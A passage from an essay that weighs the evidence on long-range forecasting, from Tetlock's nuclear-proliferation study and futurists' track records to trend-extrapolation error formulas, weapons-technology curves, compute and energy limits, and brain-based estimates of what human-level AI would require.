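Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check, because the records are missing or have changed. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Mullins found forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for dates when neither existed. A forecast of AI test scores for 2076 would very probably be impossible to check for the same reasons.

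Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities, so their records are hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent sure. Kahn and Wiener's confidence had to be inferred from indirect evidence, and most other forecasters left even less to go on.

Forecasters also usually had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. People who don't expect to be checked have less reason to be careful, so these studies may understate how accurate forecasters could be if they tried harder.

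The last difficulty is separating the effect of a forecasting method from the effect of the questions it was used on. In the old studies, each author chose the questions and the method together, so we can't use Mullins's population projections to decide whether to trust trends about AI. To find out whether trend analysis beats expert opinion, researchers would need to assign both methods to the same questions, ideally at random, and then wait at least ten years.

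### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts, avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to estimate the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

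They scored each answer with the Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance to an event that never came would score 0.81.

One baseline always predicted no change. The other gave every country the same probability, equal to the rate at which such events later occurred. Over 25 years, they occurred in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12 percent. Nobody could have known this rate in advance, so the second baseline had an unfair advantage. The nuclear specialists still beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Their average score over all periods was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the non-specialists, who also beat the baselines in most cases, but narrowly.

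When the specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the other forecasters, so they weren't simply raising more alarms.

On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a gap small enough to be chance, though both groups beat the second baseline. Errors grew about two and a half times faster than on the nuclear questions as the forecasts looked further ahead. How quickly accuracy fades evidently depends on the subject, so a single rule such as "nobody can see past five years" is too simple.

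This study is the best evidence in this section that people can forecast 25 years ahead with some skill, but it is small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear events came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

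The nuclear questions were also about the spread of a weapon that had existed since 1945, so a specialist could know which governments already had a programme and what they still lacked. Nobody has comparable knowledge of future AI systems, which may depend on methods no one has invented. The specialists' success is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers can forecast what AI will be able to do in 2076.

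### Futurists, and the difference between what and when

To avoid picking famous failures, the engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to check. Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Several others had been too vague or had mostly predicted things too far in the future.

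Supporters often credit Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, but when Luu graded the list of predictions that one such supporter had cited, the result was 7 percent. Some of the gap must come from how generously each judge reads a prediction, and Luu's grades are one person's judgment too. But Luu also gives a reason to distrust the higher figure, arguing that Kurzweil tends to round facts in his own favour. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu puts the gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

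Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, the most famous example in Erdil's essay, may yet come true. If it does, it will be one success among the great many predictions he has made.

Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the early leaders of Microsoft and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. They also tended to study their past mistakes. However, Luu chose these people from memory because they had done well, and the Wikipedia list was meant to avoid that kind of selection. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score, but mainly because he bet against other people's bad predictions, which again shows how much a score depends on the difficulty of the questions.

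The forum essay *Futurism's Track Record* is more favourable to futurists. It suggests that they have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would be technically possible, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social effects or which products people would buy. The essay presents this as an impression from reading old predictions, not as a survey result.

The larger studies fit this pattern fairly well. Kott and Perconti judged that 89 percent of the statements they assessed pointed to a promising line of research, compared with 76 percent for systems that existed. Scores were far lower in studies that required roughly the right year. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of nuclear digging shows the difference between possibility and use. American engineers had already shown that the method worked by blasting a huge crater with a nuclear device in 1962, but hardly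 anyone wanted to use it.

But a claim about what is possible is much harder to prove wrong. If a technology hasn't appeared, its supporters can answer "not yet", and Albright's judges had a grade for that. An undated prediction that machines will one day match people at every task can't be proved wrong in any particular year. This may explain part of the futurists' better record on possibility.

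Readers of the essay also disagreed about what counts as foreseeing something. One complained that futurists had missed home computers and the web. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. Others objected that magazines printed so much science fiction that a reader can find a match for almost any invention. They have a point. If we credit Leinster with home computers, we should also count Madden's muskets and all the stories about machines that nobody ever built.

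### Fifty and a hundred years

Hardly any of this evidence reaches fifty years. Albright's forecasts extended 33 years ahead, and the longest in Mullins's statistical analysis extended 36. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a published commentary, describes even the 25-year results from Tetlock's project as "medium-term".

The evidence on fifty-year forecasts comes from a few individuals, such as Turing, and from the RAND panels, though most of the panels' dates that can be checked were much less than fifty years away. In 1964 the writer Isaac Asimov also published a description of 2014, which the press praised when that year came, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that counted how much of it was right. For hundred-year forecasts, there is little evidence beyond anecdotes like Watkins's prediction of frozen meals.

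Some newer projects will eventually help. In the tournament *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the website Metaculus collected forecasts of technological and social measures over the next century. Until such projects produce results, people who disagree about the distant future have little evidence to change one another's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity held discussions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

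Tetlock also asked his 1997 group one question that covered a full century, about how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers were as follows.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war between the forecasts and 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, a single one would have reversed the ranking. The hundred-year question stays open until 2097, and even if the specialists are better forecasters, that doesn't help with the longer periods, because the two groups gave almost the same answer at fifty and a hundred years.

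## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

Half of the trend forecasts in Mullins's study came from one report on population, so their good record is weak evidence about technology. Farmer and Lafond tested technology trends directly in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and calculated how wrong a forecaster would have been by assuming that each cost would keep changing at its past rate.

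After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecaster therefore can't apply one general rate of progress to a new technology, but Farmer and Lafond did find a fairly general rule for how forecast errors grow.

### Why errors grow with forecast distance

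Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters usually fit such a line to all the past data and treat any departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*).

Here *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, the drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. Each shock is permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

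To forecast *T* years ahead, the forecaster takes the average yearly change over the last *m* years, multiplies it by *T* and adds the result to today's value. This can go wrong because *T* new shocks will pile up along the way. It can also go wrong because *m* years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast. If we measure errors in units of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

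(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*T* + *T*²/*m*).

The *T* term comes from new shocks, and the *T*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the typical shock size from the same few years, and is close to 1 unless *m* is small.

With ten years of data, *T* + *T*²/*m* is 7.5 for a five-year forecast and 300 for a fifty-year one. The square roots are 2.7 and 17.3, and the fraction in front raises them to typical errors of 3.1 and 19.6 yearly shocks. The table gives the typical error for other cases in the same unit.

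| Years ahead | With 10 years of data | With 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 19.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 37.6 | 17.7 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon, *T*, equals the length of the record, *m*. When forecasters look further ahead than their records go back, most of the error comes from their estimate of the drift. In the fifty-year forecast from ten years of data, that estimate accounts for five sixths of the squared error.

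### How well the formula works

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date using only the data available then. They estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and compared 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years with what followed. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a correction for this, which matched the data well. With ten years of data, their approximate version of the corrected formula raises the typical fifty-year error from 19.6 to about 26 yearly shocks.

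The price of solar modules fell about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. Over 50 years, the same model predicts a 150-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of ten either way, so the price might fall 15-fold or 1,500-fold. The chance that it doesn't fall is under 2 percent. The direction of the price is therefore more certain over 50 years than over 17, but the size of the change is much less certain.

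These results assume that the drift and the size of a typical shock stay the same, that the shocks follow a normal distribution, and that the unit keeps its meaning. AI benchmarks are much more like televisions, which changed between 1950 and 2010, than like kilowatt-hours of electricity, which stayed the same.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond tested only the 53 products whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record and dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which products to drop. Even among the 53, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead. They tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead because few records were longer, so using the formula for fifty years is an extrapolation.

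Forecasters can also base a trend on production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two methods and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

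### A change of pace in the 1830s

A structural break is a lasting change in the rate at which costs rise or fall. Farmer and Lafond's records contain several. Their model has no term for breaks, but their hindcast errors include the effects, and they conclude that over 20 years breaks were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Over a century, one break can matter more than everything else in the formula.

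Kott (2020), in *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*, studied weapons from 1300 to 2015 that soldiers could move and fire directly at an enemy. According to Lawrence, he used 195 weapon systems, ranging from a man with a bow to a tank. *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (Army Research Laboratory, 2019) lists the components of his composite measure as a system's mass, speed, range, crew, rate of fire and projectile energy. The most important part of the measure is the energy a weapon can direct at its target per unit of time, divided by the system's total mass. Kott reports that this quantity doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards.

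Suppose a forecaster in 1830 extended the old rate for a century. The expected rise would be

2^(100/60) ≈ 3.2 times,

while the later rate gives

2^(100/15) ≈ 102 times.

The forecast would have been too low by a factor of 32.

Five centuries of records would not have helped, because the forecaster could have learned the old rate very accurately from them but not the new one. With 530 years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical hundred-year error only 9 percent larger than if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, but a long record is valuable only if the process that produced it continues.

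Kott attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and to political upheavals such as the American and French Revolutions. A well-informed person in 1830 knew about steam engines and factories and might have guessed that weapons would improve faster, but could not have worked out how much faster from the weapons data.

Kott also points out that a steady trend can depend on new technologies repeatedly replacing old ones. Smoothbore guns overtook bows, then improved little from the mid-1600s to the early 1800s, when rifles took over. If inventors had not kept finding successors, the trend would have flattened. Ge and colleagues make the same argument about AI's training methods.

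### A smooth curve through 800 years of small arms

With a different measure, the break nearly disappears. Besides their table of infantry weapons, Kott and colleagues built a composite measure from four attributes:

composite = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*^2.0 × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39.

*V* is the projectile's speed in metres a second, *D* the effective range in metres, *M* the projectile's mass in kilograms and *R* the number of shots a minute. The exponents set how much each variable affects the composite, so doubling the range multiplies it by about 5, while doubling the rate of fire multiplies it by only 1.3.

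It is easier to work with base-10 logarithms, in which each whole unit is a tenfold difference. For the longbow,

−5.96 + 2 × 1.67 + 2.35 × 1.88 + 0.61 × (−0.99) + 0.39 × 0.70 ≈ 1.5.

Kott and colleagues then looked for a simple curve that the logarithms follow over time, and chose

1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)².

| Weapon | Year | Logarithm of composite | Value on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
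| Longbow | 1180 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne | 1350 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The first handgonne scores about a sixth as much as the longbow, so an archer in 1350 was right to think it worse. By 1455 the harquebus outscored the longbow, long before guns could match the bow's range or rate of fire. The curve is off by a factor of 1.6 to 3 for each of these weapons, which is small compared with the more than 30,000-fold rise from the longbow to the M27.

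On this curve, progress speeds up gradually. The composite would take about 180 years to double at its pace in 1300, 29 years at its pace in 1830 and 23 years at its pace in 2000. A forecaster who extended the 1830 pace for a century would have predicted an 11-fold rise, close to the curve's 13-fold rise, even though percussion caps and breech-loading rifles were about to change infantry weapons.

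The same history therefore supports opposite conclusions about hundred-year forecasts, depending on the measure. A forecast based on Kott's energy measure would have been wrong by a factor of 32, while one based on the small-arms composite would have been nearly right, although nobody in 1830 had either measure.

### How much hindsight went into the curve

To test their method, Kott and colleagues estimated the weights using only weapons available by a past date, then compared the forecast with later weapons. They forecast from 1800 to 1900, from 1800 to 2015, and from 1900 to 2015. They report only the average error over the three, which was 11 percent for the chosen curve. The percentage seems to refer to the logarithm, since that is what the curve describes. If so, the error would be about a factor of five for a modern rifle, which is still impressively accurate for a forecast of one or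 two centuries.

But a forecaster in 1800 would have had to choose the curve as well as work out the weights. Kott and colleagues compared five curves and chose this one partly because it had the smallest hindcast error. The other curves' errors ranged from 11.4 to 18 percent. The forecaster in 1800 would not have had those scores. To test the method properly, researchers would have to pick the curve first and then try it on data that had played no part in the choice.

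Knowledge of later weapons also affected which results seemed believable. With an ordinary exponential curve, the best-fitting weight for rate of fire was 0.02, so rate of fire hardly mattered. Kott and colleagues rejected this result because gunmakers had devoted so much effort to faster fire, which was sensible, but much of that effort came after 1800. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) acknowledge in *Anticipating the Next Technology* that all five curves fit the full record almost equally well. One of them has a sharp break in 1832 and fits slightly better than the smooth curve, so the small-arms data don't rule out a break.

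The choice of attributes involved hindsight too. John Smythe, who defended the longbow in 1590, would have wanted to include how often a weapon failed in the rain, and a ruler might have wanted to include how long it took to replace a thousand trained men. Range has the greatest weight in the composite, but the longbow of 1180 and the Brown Bess of 1722 had the same effective range, so a forecaster in 1800 had little reason to consider range so important.

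The method also makes a smooth result more likely, because the computer sets the weights to bring the composite as close as possible to the curve. Kott and colleagues call the composite a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. They warn that nobody can make a weapon better just by raising its score.

They forecast that the composite in 2050 will be about six times as high as that of the best current weapon, or 0.80 higher on the logarithmic scale. As a check, they added up the improvements that current research might bring. Bullets that are 10 percent faster would add 0.08, a 70 percent longer range 0.54, and bullets 80 percent heavier 0.16, for a total of 0.78. The close match is less convincing than it looks, because their sources suggested a range increase of anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, which would give totals from 0.65 to 0.95.

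The composite can't score some possible successors to the gun. A laser fires no projectile, so *M* is zero and the composite is zero, however effective the weapon. In Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050*, Kott acknowledges the same kind of limit in his model of mobile weapons, which can't account for directed energy or new materials. AI researchers face this problem whenever a new kind of system makes an old benchmark irrelevant.

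### What the formula gives for AI

AI's trends are short. METR's task time horizons go back about seven years, to GPT-2. We can put *m* = 7 into Farmer and Lafond's formula, but we also need the size of a typical yearly shock, which we can estimate only roughly from seven years of data. As a stand-in, we can use the figure for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their sample. Its cost typically departed from its trend by a factor of 2.3 in a year. That is probably too small for AI, because faster-improving technologies tended to have larger shocks.

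With these numbers, the typical error is a factor of 3 after one year, 20 after five years and 800 million after fifty. But the latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues, about 3.6 months, would multiply time horizons by 10⁵⁰ in fifty years. Even if that forecast were too high by twice the typical error on a log scale, the rise would still be about 10³²-fold. This absurd confidence comes from the formula's assumption that the drift never changes. Over fifty years of AI progress, a break in the trend threatens the forecast much more than the accumulated shocks do.

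The growth rate of AI's time horizons may already have changed. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. After ten years, the faster rate gives a horizon about 170,000 times as long as the slower one. Measured in doublings, the gap between the old and new rates grows as much in one year as the gap after the change that Kott found in the 1830s grew in 35 years.

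The essay expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

A total can also grow faster without any of its parts speeding up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Eightfold yearly growth can't last long in any case, because five years of it would turn $10 billion of revenue into about $330 trillion, roughly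 ten times the yearly output of the United States.

### When the inputs run out

Forecasters can say more about when growth in AI's inputs must slow, because chips, money and electricity have known limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives recent or projected growth rates and finds that all the main trends could feasibly continue until 2030. The last column of the table below extends each rate for fifty years.

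| Input | Growth a year | After fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by AI | 1.6-fold | 16 billion-fold |
| Power for the leading models | 2.1-fold | 10¹⁶-fold |
| Total computing power of leading AI chips | 2.3-fold | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | 10³⁰- to 10³⁵-fold |

Training runs will probably meet a limit first. The largest have been growing about twice as fast as the total stock of chips, and while running, each used about 2.5 percent of that stock when Epoch AI wrote. A run can't use more than 100 percent, which is 40 times as much. If training grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, the time until one run would need every chip is

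ln 40 / ln(4.5/2.3) ≈ 5.5 years.

That puts the limit in about 2031. Companies compete with one another and also need chips to serve their customers, so growth would have to slow before then. Longer training runs could delay the slowdown somewhat.

Electricity would be the next limit. By Epoch AI's figures, AI data centres would use about 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. If that use grew 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 10 percent of today's supply in late 2034 and all of it around 2039. If the supply also grew 3 percent a year, the 2039 date would move less than a year later. Doubling or halving Epoch AI's starting figure would shift the date by only about 18 months. Long-range forecasts usually depend more on their inputs, but this one does not because exponential growth quickly uses up any fixed supply.

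Cost sets a similar limit. Epoch AI expects the largest training cluster of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of present American output. If that cost then doubled every year, it would equal all of present American output by about 2037. Companies already spend on this scale, though not on a single cluster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

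Even if growth slows, training runs could become far larger. Suppose the computing power of the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year until 2031, then 2.3-fold a year until 2040, and after that only as fast as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's figures imply an efficiency gain of about 1.44-fold a year, since computing power grows 2.3-fold while electricity use grows 1.6-fold. By 2076 training runs would be about 10¹³ times as large as in 2025, compared with 10³³ times at the present rate. Even the lower figure is generous, because reaching it would require AI to use nearly all the world's electricity and chips to keep improving for half a century.

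A forecast of computing power also does not establish what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI extends benchmark scores only where they have already begun to rise with scale. It gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task that did not yet show much improvement. In November 2026, the maintainers of Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician and Claude had found together. This wasn't quite such a case, because Claude had help, but nobody could have predicted the proof by extending a flat trend.

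### If AI does the research

Epoch AI considers the automation of research one of the most credible reasons that AI progress might depart from its current trend. AI companies' own evidence on whether this has begun is mixed. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new model, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But the new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

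Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reports. By September, AI did most of the work in 91 percent of code changes, up from about 44 percent in April, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of them.

The two statements are compatible. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much, because coding is only part of the work. If a share *s* of research time goes into coding and AI makes that part *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

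1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With invented values of 30 percent for *s* and 10 for *k*, research goes 1.37 times as fast. If ideas are also getting harder to find, that speedup might only keep progress at its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in the lab's gains without changing the trend, just as new kinds of gun kept Kott's curve rising.

Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely or referring to the weeks since the report. The report relies on a measured index, so it is better evidence about the pace up to October than an interview remark from someone with a stake in the lab's reputation.

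METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, estimating from largely redacted evidence that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The two companies may differ, or their indexes may measure different things. Either way, a year or so of data is too little to tell whether AI progress has reached a lasting new rate, as progress in weapons did in the 1830s, or has sped up temporarily.

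Limits on inputs would slow progress, while automating research would speed it up. On the combined benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1 unit apart, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, they would gain 22 units from 2036 to 2076. If scarce chips and electricity halved the pace, the gain would be 11 units, and if automated research doubled it, the gain would be 44. If both happened, the effects would cancel and the original projection of 22 units would be correct only by coincidence.

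## What can be said about distant AI without extending a trend?

All the projections for 2076 so far start from a measured rate of progress. Some forecasters instead ask what is physically possible. The laws of physics will be the same in 2126 as in 2030, so their answers aren't less reliable just because they concern the distant future, though they usually don't include dates.

### The brain as an existence proof

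The human brain does everything people count as thinking on about 20 watts. Erdil turns this existence proof into a list of resources that should be enough for a neural network to do any mental task a person can do:

- a computer that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the brain's own rate
- about 10²⁴ operations of training
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations
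- as much training data as a person takes in over the same period of learning.

The training figure follows from the brain's rate. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴. The limit on the algorithm's size comes from the genome, which has to hold the instructions for building a brain that can learn. (At two bits a letter the whole human genome is about 750 megabytes, so Erdil is presumably counting only the part that matters.)

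Erdil thinks that for most tasks, developers already have everything on the list except the algorithm. The largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations, which by this measure is more than a hundred human lifetimes of learning, yet the resulting models still do some ordinary work badly. If the numbers are right, today's learning methods are much worse than the brain's in many areas.

The brain's rate of computation is the least certain number. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated the rate in several ways. One method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷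 operations a second. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives a higher range, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

At 10²¹ operations per second, a lifetime of learning would take 10³⁰ operations, ten thousand times the 10²⁶ that developers have passed. Carlsmith's figures therefore make it probable, but not certain, that Erdil is right that computing power is no longer the obstacle.

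Carlsmith compares estimating AI's computing needs from the human brain to planning a brick bridge with only one other bridge to study. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Computing power alone would not be enough, and Carlsmith warns that creating the right software could be extremely or even prohibitively difficult.

### From a brain to a probability

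Erdil also tries to estimate how soon developers might find the missing algorithm. By early 2025 they had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, which leaves 15 to 19 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the ceiling of 10⁴⁵. Erdil assumes that the discovery is equally likely to fall in any of them, and that the total will grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by 2030. The chance of success by then is between

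3/19 ≈ 16 percent and 3/15 = 20 percent.

Erdil halves the higher figure to 10 percent to allow for the model being wrong, but argues that the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

Erdil chose the even spread for lack of a better one, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the answer with 15 orders of magnitude left if the likelihood instead falls or rises in a straight line.

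| Where the discovery probably lies | Chance in the next three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal likelihood | 20% |
| Nearer to what developers have already used | 36% |
| Nearer to the 10⁴⁵ ceiling | 4% |

Someone who thinks researchers search far more cleverly than evolution did would favour 36 percent, while someone who thinks evolution by luck found something very hard to find would favour 4 percent. Nobody has a measurement that would settle which view is right.

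The ceiling of 10⁴⁵ operations may be wrong too. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced human intelligence, so its success on Earth doesn't show that it usually succeeds. If it fails on most planets, a typical search might need more than that.

This method still relies on a trend, the thousandfold growth in computation, and applying it to 2076 requires a growth figure for fifty years. If growth slows as chips and electricity run short, training runs might still become 10¹³ times as large as in 2025. If the total grew by the same factor, the chance of success by 2076 would be between 13/19 and 13/15, or 68 to 87 percent, before any discount for the possibility that the model is wrong. This high estimate depends on half a century of better chips as well as on the even spread.

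Kurzweil's simpler forecast used Moore's law to predict human-level AI by 2029. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times Erdil's figure. If chips double in power every two years, this tenfold difference moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

Software is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's calculation. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That was 40 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Carlsmith notes that Kurzweil knew hardware wasn't enough and offered further arguments about software. Erdil's estimate at least treats the search for an algorithm as the uncertain part, so it produces a spread of probabilities instead of a single year like Kurzweil's.

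### Leonardo's bearings and Leonardo's wings

An engineer can sometimes show that a machine would work long before anyone can build it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom, Eric Drexler gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who proposed ball bearings about three hundred years before people used them. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage well, and lacked only parts that were hard and precise enough. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time had a science of aerodynamics, but he was right that flight was possible, since birds already flew.

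Drexler calls this kind of study exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes another of his examples, early twentieth-century rocketry. The physics of rocket propulsion was well understood before anyone had the skills to build large spacecraft. The method works because engineers rarely need exact answers. A designer doesn't have to know exactly how much stress a bridge cable is under, or exactly how much would snap it, as long as the cable is clearly strong enough.

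Drexler doesn't claim that the method gives dates. In a race towards the limits of physics, he writes, "the finish line is predictable", but the runners' path and pace are not. The space shuttle was clearly possible, but forecasts of its cost and first launch were wrong by billions of dollars and several years. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson, the economist who asked experts how far AI had come, accepts the physics in Drexler's later work but finds no argument for expecting advanced nanotechnology suddenly or soon. He warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in 27 years, and so had one to three centuries left. His estimate also extends a trend, since it assumes a constant pace, and the arithmetic gives 63 to 243 years.

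Experts can also disagree about what physics permits. According to *K Eric Drexler* (2018), a short profile, the Nobel Prize winner Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's molecular machines were impossible, and Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was criticizing.

Human-level AI is more like Leonardo's wings than his bearings. The brain proves that it is possible, as birds did for flight, but engineers have no theory for calculating from a design what a trained model will be able to do, so developers find out by training the model and testing it. We can therefore use exploratory engineering to learn a good deal about future chips, but much less about what the AI running on them will be able to do.

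### The least energy a calculation can use

For chips, physics supplies an actual number. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information, which Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives as

*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is

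1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, and Carlsmith estimates that the limit with present circuit designs is about 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is 10,000 times the 10¹⁵ that is probably enough to match a brain, so Landauer's principle allows machines to do far more than a brain on the same power.

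Physical limits rule out some forecasts, such as training runs continuing to grow at their present rate into the 2070s. A run would then need about 10⁶¹ operations. Even if each operation erased only one bit at room temperature, the run would take at least 2.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 2.4 million years.

A computer could in theory get around the limit by performing very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits. The limit therefore restricts computers of the present kind but doesn't set a clear upper bound on intelligence.

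Landauer's limit doesn't depend on what people do, so it can't be used to predict when technology will reach it. Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives Drexler's view that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law". Even if he is right, a technology could take ten years or ten thousand to reach those limits.

### Will everything possible eventually happen?

A forecaster who knows that human-level AI is possible needs a further premise to conclude that it will happen. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes one, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Since the brain shows that human-level thinking is physically possible, the conjecture implies that machines will eventually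 achieve it.

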